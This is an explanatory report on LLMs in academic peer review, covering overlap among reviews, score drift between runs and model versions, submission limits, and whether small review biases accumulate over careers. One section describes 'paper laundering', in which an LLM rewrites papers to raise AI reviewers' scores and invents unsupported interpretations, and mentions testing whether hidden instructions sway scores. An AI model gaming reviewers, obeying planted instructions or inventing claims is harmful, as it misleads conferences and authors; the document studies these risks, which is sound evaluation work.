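| Reviews flagged as LLM text by the detector MELD | 44.6% | 62.7% |

Overlap also rose at ICML in 2026, at NeurIPS in 2025 and at two groups of journals, F1000 and PLOS. At ICLR it stayed between 9% and 11% from 2020 to 2025, but those figures come from final reviews, so only the 2026 and 2027 figures are directly comparable. The 2027 review form also replaced "weaknesses" with "critical weaknesses", which may have led reviewers to name the same main faults.

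The increase is large in relative terms, but reviewers still mostly raise different problems. In 2027, the first two reviewers had not raised three-quarters of the points that a third made. At ICLR in 2026, two reviewers together missed about 85% of the problems that a third raised, while the eight LLMs in Mueller's panel missed 33% to 47% of the human reviewers' points. The two studies matched problems differently, and eight reviewers have more chances than two to raise the same point, but people clearly miss most of one another's points as well.

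To see whether LLMs were involved, Gusev compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, two flagged reviews overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. The gap was 5.4 points across five journal sources. Because the pairs were compared within a paper, the gap can't be explained by flagged reviews going to papers with more obvious faults.

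Similar wording, which may make problems easier to match, can explain only part of the greater overlap among LLM-written reviews. Gusev tested its effect by having an LLM rewrite two human reviews of each of 600 older papers without changing their points. Polishing the language raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9.

The detector might also tend to flag people who raise common criticisms, whether or not they use an LLM. In that case, the gap should also appear in reviews from before ChatGPT. Gusev took the 45% of ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 with the highest detector scores and treated them as flagged. Pairs of these reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than other pairs in 2020 and about as much in 2023. A gap also appeared with a second detector, GigaCheck, even though it flagged far fewer recent reviews.

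These results don't prove that LLMs caused the rise. The comparison within papers controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A hurried reviewer may be more likely both to use an LLM and to mention only the obvious faults. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, an increase of 3.7 points compared with 9.3 across all pairs. The rest of the rise was associated with flagged reviews, but the unflagged ones may include LLM use that left no trace in the text. LLMs also did the extracting and grouping, and no person checked the grouping.

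A randomised trial could separate the effect of LLMs from the effect of the people who use them. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a stricter or looser policy, but its public records do not show which policy each review fell under, so Gusev could not use the random assignment. Kim and colleagues, who ran the trial, could compare the overlap under the two policies. They would need a large effect or many papers to detect a difference, because the share of reviews containing LLM text differed by only about 13 percentage points between the policies.

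Reviewers who make the same criticism may both be right. If two reviewers independently find that a proof is broken, their agreement is useful confirmation. It misleads an area chair when both got the criticism from the same model, because the area chair then seems to have two opinions when there is only one.

### The same model on another day

Language models do not always give a paper the same score when they review it again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study by Zongrui Yang's team, which had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%.

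In Voss's article, all ten scores were identical 56.5% of the time, although the title suggests that this is the share of scores that drifted. Ten identical scores is a demanding test. If every paper had the same chance of getting its usual score on each run, that chance would have to be about 94% to produce this result. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

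Some models score the same paper more consistently than others. In their experiment on writing style, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each LLM reviewer score each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a model's scores for one paper ranged from about 0.5 to 1.24 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Scores from different people reviewing the same ICLR paper have a standard deviation of about 1.5, so even the least consistent model varied less than a group of human reviewers.

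An inconsistent model can also be biased. If a paper deserves a 5 and an LLM gives it 6, 8, 7, 6 and 8 in five runs, the scores vary by up to two points and still average two points too high. Another 50 runs would give a more precise estimate of the model's average score but would not correct the bias.

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini, an older model, rate 232 papers from their abstracts up to five times each. Averaging five ratings instead of using one raised the correlation between the model's ranking of the papers and the human assessments from 0.40 to 0.48. But when they counted any score of 6 or more as an acceptance, the model agreed with the human decisions hardly more often than chance, however many ratings they averaged, because its scores were too high for that threshold. When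 they moved the threshold so that the model rejected about as many papers as people did, the agreement improved greatly.

### A new version, a different verdict

That remedy works only until the provider replaces the model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, before the conference had made any decisions. Each model rated the 24 papers in the main sample from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as favouring acceptance.

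| Reviewer | Share of papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |

The exact percentages are uncertain with so few papers, so Guo preregistered a larger test. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 10%. Opus 5.5 favoured rejecting 95 papers that Opus 4.6 favoured accepting, and none changed from reject to accept. Random variation between runs cannot explain this, since repeating the reviews of the main sample changed only one verdict for each version.

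Telling the models how many papers to accept did not help either. When the prompt stated that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that only the top 30% should get a 3 or a 4, Opus 4.6 gave those ratings to 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 gave them to 12%.

Opus 5.5 is a harsher reviewer than Opus 4.6, partly because of the criticisms it writes. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the written reviews and had both versions rate the remaining text without seeing the paper. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points. Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these lists against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. The newer version therefore seems to have become harsher by finding more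 real faults, although this relies on another LLM's judgment.

The models' rankings of the papers changed much less than their ratings. Guo asked the models to estimate where each paper stood among all submissions, and the estimates from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73 across 57 papers. When each version accepted the 30% of papers it ranked highest, the two agreed on 83% of decisions, compared with 57% when Guo used their ratings. A rule that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5. A conference could therefore use an LLM's ranking more safely than its scores, but would still have to check each new version against human decisions. Guo plans to compare the rankings with ICLR's own decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

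Models from different companies also vary widely in strictness. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four LLMs review 200 articles published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

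Such disagreement is compatible with the finding that LLMs make the same mistakes. A lenient model may average 7 and a strict one 4, yet each may score the same good paper two points below its own average. The shared misjudgment is harder to see and correct than the difference in strictness.

Guo had four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5) review 12 papers that had won awards at major conferences, and all four favoured rejecting the same 6. If their rejections had been independent, they would have agreed on only two or three. Twelve papers are too few to settle much, and an award does not prove that a paper deserved one. All four models also pointed out the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of another award winner, but they gave it different weight and rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

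### How much testing would be enough?

Baumann, Pei and colleagues argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 position paper, that current AI systems should not write paper reviews. A system would first have to preserve the variety of views that several reviewers provide, and authors must not be able to raise a paper's scores without improving the science. The researchers tested current models on both conditions.

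The researchers measured variety by converting each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then calculating how similar the lists were. For 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.811 for the conference's own reviews and 0.882 for reviews that the researchers generated with AI agents. The AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, at 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for the conference's reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers.

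The difference was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if Pangram had labelled them as fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. The simulation may have exaggerated the effect because it used a single prompt, whereas real reviewers use many models and prompts. The similarity measure also mixes the content of reviews with their wording, a weakness that Gusev's count of shared problems mostly avoids.

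The pattern was clearer in the scores, where AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers often agree little with one another too. Guo found that in the initial ICLR 2027 reviews, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. The much higher correlation between AI scores fits Mueller's finding that LLMs agree with one another for reasons that human reviewers do not share.

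Average human scores also predicted the conference's decision better than average AI scores did on the 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. If one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Some of this gap probably arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is less noisy.

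To test whether authors could game AI reviewers' scores, Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite papers using their source files and AI reviews, with no new experiments or human checking. This "paper laundering", as they call it, cost about $0.25 per paper and raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompts and models. The rewrites added emphatic words but also hedges. Hedges lowered scores in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, so the gain probably came from more than confident wording. The LLM also invented some interpretations that the results did not support, and the rewritten papers became more similar to one another.

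One objection is that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent too. *APRES* (2026) ran an experiment modelled on those at NeurIPS and found that LLM committees could reach much more consistent decisions than human committees. However, committees built from different model families agreed less reliably, in some cases less than a random baseline. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors partly cancel out because they are spread over many people with different expertise, while LLMs trained on similar data share errors. Similarly, one rewriting method raised scores from several models, whereas a trick that fools one human reviewer may not fool the next.

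This is a good argument against treating consistency as fairness, but it makes human errors sound more independent than they are. Many reviewers favor famous authors, for example, and averaging does not remove that preference. Whether AI review is worse depends on how strongly errors are correlated in each case, which Mueller's study began to measure.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to meet three requirements before using an AI system at scale. Organisers should test whether hidden instructions or laundered papers change the system's scores. They should show that it finds errors accurately with few false alarms, which make up as much as 35% of the errors some current tools report. They should also publish its prompts, the model version and how they use the results. The researchers set no numerical limit for false alarms or for how similar reviews may be, so a conference could claim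 to have met the requirements without convincing its critics.

They are more willing to automate tasks whose results a person can check quickly, such as finding formatting errors or invented references. Even if a system passed every test, it would still be unclear who is responsible for a wrong decision, and they want surveys of authors and reviewers to help decide how much to automate. As examples of proper testing, they cite ICLR's 2025 feedback trial and two experiments planned for 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without an LLM, with open-ended help or with structured help, and area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which group each came from. EMNLP shows authors an AI review only after the rebuttal period, asks them how accurate it was, and does not use it in the decision.

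## What does an acceptance or a rejection do to a career?

Papers at leading AI conferences help people get jobs, tenure and grants, but the best measurements of how a single decision affects a career come from research grants. In the Netherlands, young scientists who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed one. A larger replication in other countries found a much smaller advantage. Published papers now also help researchers submit new ones. ICLR and the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) limit each researcher to one submission with no previously published author, and ACL Rolling Review enters papers without a qualified reviewer in a lottery.

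### What depends on a conference paper

According to ICLR's programme chairs, institutions rely on publication when they allocate jobs, tenure and grants because research often takes years to show its value, and acceptance serves as an early sign of quality. The chairs know the field well, but they don't measure how much one more paper improves a person's chances. The number of papers a person needs for a doctoral place, a research job or a visa also differs by institution and country.

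A public rejection can do harm of its own. ICLR reveals who wrote a rejected paper after the decisions, and who wrote a withdrawn paper immediately. In a survey of machine learning researchers, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), many respondents wrote that a rejected paper online under their name could damage their reputation, especially early in a career. Of those who had avoided fully open conferences, more than half mentioned resubmission bias, which is reviewers' tendency to judge a paper more harshly if they know another conference rejected it. Some said they had substantially revised a paper and still received word-for-word copies of its old reviews. The survey reports the fears and experiences of people who chose to answer, so it does not show how often rejection harms a career.

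Rejection also delays publication. ICLR plans to announce its 2027 decisions in December 2026. If ICML follows the same calendar in 2027 as in 2026, authors who resubmit a rejected paper there will wait until the end of April for a decision, which could be too late for a student about to graduate. Delays at journals are similar. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), which simulates journal publishing and tenure, notes that each resubmission to another journal of similar rank can add three to six months.

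### Just above and just below the line

Researchers whose work succeeds early tend to do better later. The early success may have helped them, or they may have been stronger from the start. To separate the two explanations, statisticians compare people just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose a funder ranks 100 proposals and funds the top 15. The applicants ranked 15th and 16th are almost equally good, and different reviewers might have swapped them. If, over many competitions, the people just above the line do much better afterwards than those just below it, the decision itself is the likely cause.

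Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this method to a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. The programme suits it because funding is strictly by score, so every winner scored higher than every non-winner. The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked non-winners.

| Later outcome | Narrowly missed the early grant | Narrowly won it |
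|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow non-winners, not counting the first grant. Later funding did not differ significantly between winners ranked next to each other, or between neighbouring non-winners. The gap appeared only at the cutoff between winners and non-winners, as expected if the decision caused it.

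Part of the gap arose because people who narrowly missed the first grant applied less often for a mid-career grant. Among those who applied, 44% of the earlier winners succeeded (26 out of 59), compared with 25% of the others (10 out of 40). If the people who narrowly missed had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, applying less often explains 5 of the 16 points, and a lower success rate explains the rest.

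The winners' higher success rate did not come from improved research, at least as measured by publications and citations, which showed no jump at the funding line. Bol and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, or that the money may have given winners time to write better proposals. A process in which one success raises the chance of the next is called cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect.

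The Dutch figures may be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University, combined more than 109,000 applications to six funders in Canada, Luxembourg, Austria and Britain. Overall, 26% of applicants who had won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants near the cut-off, it was 20% compared with 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to reflect differences between the applicants.

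The replication supports the finding that people who miss a grant apply again less often than those who win one. Among applicants of average quality, an estimated 36% of those funded applied again within five years, compared with 29% of those unfunded. The replication found no clear sign that reviewers gave past winners higher scores on later applications. But it could follow people only within one funder, so it missed applications they made elsewhere.

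### Do people who narrowly fail do better later?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) applied the same idea to grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. It compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant, averaging $1.3 million, with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on all eleven characteristics the researchers checked, including past publications and the reputation of their institutions.

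A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Some of those who disappeared may have continued with other funding or found research jobs in companies, so this figure does not measure how many left science.

Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person, even though those who stayed received an average of $290,000 less from the NIH in that period.

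Failure may have taught them something or made them work harder. Or the less successful scientists may have left, which would raise the average of those who remained. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom write hit papers 20% of the time and half 10% of the time, for an average of 15%. If 12 people from the weaker half leave after a near miss, the average of the other 88 rises to 15.7%, although nobody has improved.

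Wang and colleagues tested whether departures explained the near-miss group's better results by removing the same share of people from the winning group, choosing those with the most papers and the fewest hits. The near-miss group still did better, so the researchers concluded that departures alone could not explain the difference. The replication casts doubt on this conclusion. Unfunded scientists may apply again mainly when their recent papers have done well, and removing winners does not reproduce that selection. When the replication team counted everyone near the cut-off, whether or not they had applied again, funded and unfunded scientists had nearly the same citation rates.

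The evidence that a near miss discourages people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves them. It is hard to defend an unfair rejection as good training if the comparison leaves out the people it drove away.

### Why papers are not grants

One conference decision probably matters less than one of these grants. Acceptance brings no money, and researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere within weeks. NeurIPS rejected 1,264 papers in 2014, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) traced 680 of them. At least 246 appeared at venues the study regards as top-tier, including AAAI, ICML and later editions of NeurIPS. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A good paper can therefore still succeed after a wrong rejection, but the study could not find the other 584 papers, and it followed papers rather than their authors.

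Bol and colleagues expected the Matthew effect to be especially strong in funding because grant reviewers use the applicant's past achievements as a criterion. Reviewers at a double-blind conference should not know those achievements, so an earlier acceptance should help less with the next paper than an earlier grant does with the next grant. It can still help when the same person applies for a job.

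On the other hand, conference decisions come earlier in people's careers. The Dutch applicants had doctorates and the American ones were leading their own projects, while many conference authors are students who may still be deciding whether to stay in research. A second rejection may affect a student more than it affects a scientist who has published for years, but the grant studies did not include students, so they cannot show this.

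The same method is harder to apply to conferences because they have no strict score cut-off. Area chairs can accept a paper with a lower average score than one they reject, perhaps because they know something the scores do not show. A researcher may also have several papers in one round, so two otherwise similar careers rarely differ by a single decision.

### Past acceptances now affect who may submit

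For the 2026 conference, ICLR excused papers from its reviewing duty if none of their authors was qualified to review. For 2027, it kept this exemption but limited each person to one such paper. According to ICLR's author guidelines, one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals is enough to qualify. CVPR adopted the same limit for 2027 with a different list of venues. ACL Rolling Review has no fixed allowance for newcomers. Since October 2026, it has guaranteed reviews only to papers that have a qualified person willing to review or serve as a chair.

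| | ICLR 2027 | CVPR 2027 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers without a qualified reviewer | One per author | One per author | Lottery for spare reviewing capacity |
| Papers over the limit or not drawn | Random desk rejection until every author is within the limit | Desk rejection | Desk rejection |
| Most papers any author may submit | 20 | 25 | 20, of which 5 as first author |

The limit applies to the paper's whole author list. A student who has never published can be on several ICLR submissions if each has a qualified co-author, but on only one that doesn't.

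The organisers' main reason is the shortage of reviewers. ICLR's chairs reported that about 40% of the 2026 papers without a qualified author came from people who had submitted more than one such paper. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of all papers without a qualified author, and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author on its reviewing committee. The chairs acknowledge that many papers without a qualified author were excellent, and say they want to ration reviewers' time, not to exclude people by their qualifications.

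ACL Rolling Review rejected the idea of a free first submission because it would not have solved the reviewer shortage. In May 2026, 38% of submissions came with no reviewer, and most of the people behind them had submitted only one paper. Between January and May, submissions rose by 62% and reviewers by 23%, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). The letter attributes the overload to too many properly prepared papers submitted in good faith, so bad papers are not the only problem.

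When a conference limits how many papers people can submit based on their past acceptances, one decision creates a lasting difference between them. Suppose two students without senior co-authors submit equally good papers to ICLR, and only one is accepted, by chance. The following year, under the same rules, that student could submit several papers, while the other could still submit only one.

The qualifying lists also differ between conferences. An author whose only paper is at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, qualifies at ICLR but not at CVPR, while an author whose only paper is at SIGGRAPH, a graphics conference, qualifies at CVPR but not at ICLR. ICLR's chairs admit that the rule may constrain experienced researchers from other fields, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. They also expect some qualified reviewers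 to offer themselves as co-authors on papers they did not contribute to.

STOC 2027 allows every author up to five submissions, regardless of past success. It also dropped author anonymity, partly because its organisers want authors to stand behind their work. Newcomers may therefore lose some of the protection that anonymity gave them.

### Who has most to lose from one wrong decision

Rejection affects people with few papers the most. At ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%, an author with one paper had a 73% chance of getting nothing accepted. For an author with ten papers, the chance was about 4% if the papers were of average quality and the decisions were independent. One unfair rejection can therefore take away a student's only acceptance of the year, while an established group may hardly notice it.

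The general limit of 20 papers barely affects established researchers. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded it in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. But a student can be harmed when a senior author exceeds it. Suppose a professor is on 21 papers, one of which is a student's only submission. If ICLR removes one at random, the student has a 1 in 21 chance of being left with no submission, while the professor loses less than 5% of theirs.

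*Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) proposes rejecting papers by authors with many submissions before papers by authors with few. It argues that a setback hurts early-career researchers more than senior ones, based partly on a study by Wang and colleagues. That study covered only junior scientists, so it cannot show that they are hurt more than senior ones. The proposal still makes sense without this evidence, because losing one's only paper is a larger loss than losing one of 21.

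Researchers outside large groups have a further disadvantage because they are less likely to have a colleague who qualifies as a reviewer. ACL Rolling Review lets a non-author fill this role, but that person must know the paper, vouch for its quality and take on reviewing work, and can do so for at most two submissions. A student in a well-connected laboratory can find such a person more easily than someone working alone. To offset this, ACL Rolling Review has broadened its reviewer criteria and proposed matching newcomers with mentors. It also promises to draw more papers from the lottery if more people volunteer to review.

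## Do small biases add up over many review cycles?

Small biases can add up in theory, but nobody has measured whether they do at AI conferences. If authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere, a small penalty lowers their chance of eventual acceptance by a smaller proportion than it lowers their chance on the first attempt. If a career requires many acceptances, or success in one selection after another, the same penalty lowers the chance of success by a larger proportion. Some researchers fear that authors will have fewer ways around a mistake if many institutions rely on the same algorithm. Others reply that this would change which people get left out, but not how many people do.

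### Where the claim comes from

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that nine LLMs tended to prefer authors from famous universities. They warn in their discussion that even small systematic biases can have significant consequences over many review cycles and academic careers. The only source they cite for this is the survey experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which an author's university made almost no difference to how scientists rated an abstract.

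That experiment did not follow anyone's career. Nielsen and colleagues found near-zero, inconsistent bias, but caution that even small effects "may produce large population-level variations if they accumulate" over scientific careers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeat the claim without the "if", but neither paper tests whether small effects accumulate.

A weak citation does not make the claim wrong. Simple arithmetic shows when it would hold.

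### One small penalty, step by step

Suppose a conference accepts 27% of submissions, about ICLR's rate in 2026, and papers' overall scores follow a normal distribution. The cut-off is then 0.613 standard deviations above the average. Suppose also that some authors' papers are just as good as everyone else's but score 0.05 standard deviations too low. This figure is hypothetical, but it is about half the largest average bias that Nielsen and colleagues could not rule out. The cut-off for these authors is effectively 0.663 standard deviations above the average, so 25.4% of their papers are accepted. That is 1.6 percentage points below the conference's rate, which makes their papers 6% less likely to be accepted.

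Authors usually try again after a rejection. In *Science Utopia* (2026), a simulation of a research community, authors made between 2.6 and 2.8 submissions for every new paper by the tenth year. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance of three failures, which gives 1 − 0.730³ = 61.1% for ordinary authors and 1 − 0.746³ = 58.4% for penalised ones. Compared with a single attempt, the gap grows to 2.7 percentage points but shrinks in relative terms, with penalised authors 4.4% less likely to succeed.

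Now suppose that each author submits ten papers, once each, and wants a job whose employer expects at least five acceptances. If *p* is the chance of acceptance for one paper, the chance of exactly *k* acceptances is C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* papers out of ten. With *p* = 0.27, this gives 7.5% for five acceptances, 2.3% for six and 0.6% for seven or more, a total of 10.4%. For penalised authors, *p* = 0.254 and the total is 8.3%, so they are 20% less likely to qualify, although their chance with any single paper is only 6% lower.

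| Outcome | Ordinary author | Penalised author | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper accepted at the first attempt | 27.0% | 25.4% | 6% |
| One paper accepted within three attempts | 61.1% | 58.4% | 4% |
| Average number accepted out of ten | 2.70 | 2.54 | 6% |
| At least one accepted out of ten | 95.7% | 94.6% | 1% |
| At least three accepted out of ten | 53.4% | 48.5% | 9% |
| At least five accepted out of ten | 10.4% | 8.3% | 20% |
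| At least seven accepted out of ten | 0.56% | 0.38% | 32% |

The calculation assumes that the papers are equally good on average, that every conference applies the same penalty, and that too few authors are penalized to move the cut-off. It also assumes that decisions are independent, which is unrealistic for resubmissions because a weak paper is still weak at the next conference. If a paper's scores at successive conferences had a correlation of 0.5, close to what the two NeurIPS committees showed, the chance of success within three attempts would be about 49% without the penalty and 47% with it. The relative gap would still be under 5%.

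*Prior and Prejudice* (2020) examines bias against resubmitted papers among novice reviewers. Such a bias would lower a paper's chance of acceptance at each new attempt, so resubmission would close less of the gap that small biases create.

### When the gap stays the same and when it widens

More review cycles do not by themselves increase the relative effect of a bias. An author who submits 100 papers can expect 27 acceptances without the penalty and 25.4 with it, a 6% reduction, the same as if the author had submitted ten. If an institution simply counted accepted papers, the penalty would reduce an author's total by the same percentage over a career as in a single round.

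The relative gap widens when someone applies a cut-off to the total number of accepted papers, and it widens further as the cut-off rises, as the last rows of the table show. Few authors get five papers out of ten accepted, so a small drop in the average removes a large share of that group. But higher cut-offs also concern fewer people. Among 1,000 authors of each kind, 104 ordinary and 83 penalised ones would reach five acceptances, a difference of 21. A small bias would therefore have the largest effect on hiring by very selective employers, although most authors would never notice it.

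A career with several selections in a row produces a similar effect. A rejected paper can still succeed at another conference, but a person who wants a professorship has to obtain a doctoral place, then a research job, then a permanent post. If the penalised group were 6% less likely to pass each of four such selections, its members would be 22% less likely to pass all four, since 0.94⁴ = 0.78.

Cumulative advantage can also increase the effect of a bias. Suppose an author's first acceptance raises the chance for every later paper from 27% to 37%, perhaps because it attracts better collaborators. An author whose first paper is accepted can then expect 3.33 acceptances from the next nine, compared with 2.98 for an author whose first paper is rejected. Acceptance of the first paper therefore adds 1.35 expected acceptances over the ten submissions, instead of one. A bias that affected only the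 first submission would reduce expected acceptances by about a third more than it would without cumulative advantage.

The strength of this feedback is uncertain. The Dutch grant study found that an early success had a large effect, but the larger replication found a small one. Conferences that limit submissions by authors without earlier publications create some feedback through their rules. LLMs might add to it when they can see who wrote a paper, since every model in *Justice in Judgment* tended to favour authors with long publication records.

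### Promotions in a simulated company

The best-known demonstration that small biases can accumulate is a 1996 computer simulation of a company by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich. According to Lane's statistics page *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, the simulation's main result was that a bias accounting for only 1% of the variance in promotions could cause large differences between the shares of men and women who reached the higher levels of management.

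Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, describe how such a simulation works and extend it. The company has eight levels, each with a fixed number of jobs. In their version, employees work on projects that succeed or fail at random, which raises or lowers their "promotability". At each promotion cycle, 15% of the people at every level leave at random, and the employees with the highest promotability move up to replace them. New recruits at the bottom are equally likely to be men or women.

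Without bias, every level stays evenly divided between men and women. Du and colleagues then gave men on average 3% more credit for a success and 3% less blame for a failure, and added a few other disadvantages for women that earlier research had documented. Men came to dominate the upper levels. The women who reached the top had completed more successful projects than the men there.

The most frequent disadvantages did the most damage. Missing out on a "stretch" project, which counted three times as much as an ordinary one, could change someone's career, but such projects were too rare to affect the balance at every level. This is a reason to take a small bias in every review seriously, since an active researcher receives dozens of reviews but perhaps two or three job decisions.

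However, a bias of "1% of the variance" is larger than it sounds. With equal numbers of men and women, it means that the groups' average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations. That is four times the penalty in the worked example and nearly twice the largest penalty that Nielsen and colleagues could not rule out. At a conference with a 27% acceptance rate, a penalty of that size would lower an author's chance of acceptance to 20.8% on the first attempt. The simulation therefore shows what a moderate bias can do in a hierarchy with many levels, and its results cannot be assumed to hold for a bias several times smaller.

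The number of selections matters too. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) repeated the exercise with companies of about 760, 3,600 and 27,500 managers. Women held a larger share of the upper posts in the smaller companies, which had fewer levels between the bottom and the top. Even a bias of 5% of the variance did not push women's share of the upper levels below the researchers' target of 17%. Their share fell below it only when the simulation included further disadvantages on top of biased ratings.

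Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that its result depended on three conditions. The company had to go through decades of ordinary promotion cycles. The gap between men's and women's average ratings had to stay constant, with equal variation within each group. People also had to leave at a low, constant rate unrelated to their performance. The bias had less effect when departures depended more on performance.

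Conference reviewing only partly meets these conditions. Researchers can go through several review cycles a year, so many cycles take less time than they would in a company. But the gap is unlikely to stay constant, because providers replace their models every few months. Researchers also do not leave at random, since those who narrowly miss a grant apply less often afterwards. This could weaken the accumulation if weaker researchers leave, or strengthen it if those rejected because of the bias leave.

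Psychologists have had the same argument about small effects in their own research. In *Small Effects* (2022), Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow argued that small effects are normal in a complex world and can have large consequences when they build up over time or across many people. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues replied in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* (2023) that this reasoning could make any effect look important. Other processes may counteract an effect as it spreads, so researchers who call it important should explain, in a way others can check, how it would grow and what might limit it.

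By that standard, the sentence in *Justice in Judgment* is incomplete. It gives no mechanism by which biases would add up, and at least one process in conference reviewing, resubmission, works against accumulation. How well resubmission does this depends on whether the next conference judges the paper independently of the last one.

### The same model at every conference

In the worked example, each conference judges a resubmitted paper independently. Suppose instead that three conferences let the same LLM decide, with the same cut-off, and that it always gives an unchanged paper the same score. Resubmitting the paper then doesn't improve its chances. The chances of acceptance return to 27.0% and 25.4%, and the relative gap to 6%. All three conferences reject 73% of papers, compared with 39% when their decisions are independent.

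In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use "systemic failure" to mean that a person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure how far decisions converge on the same people by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means no convergence. In their example, the observed rate is 0.73 and the expected rate is 0.39, so the ratio is about 1.9.

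Researchers tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people more often. On three standard fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably did. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group averages could miss people whom every system rejects.

The results were mixed for systems built on one large general-purpose model. The systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the model than when they adjusted the whole model. Reviewers who use LLMs mostly type instructions into a commercial product without adjusting the model, which this experiment did not cover. Gusev found that reviewers at ICLR increasingly raise the same problems, but this finding compares reviewers of the same paper at the same conference. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for successive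 conferences.

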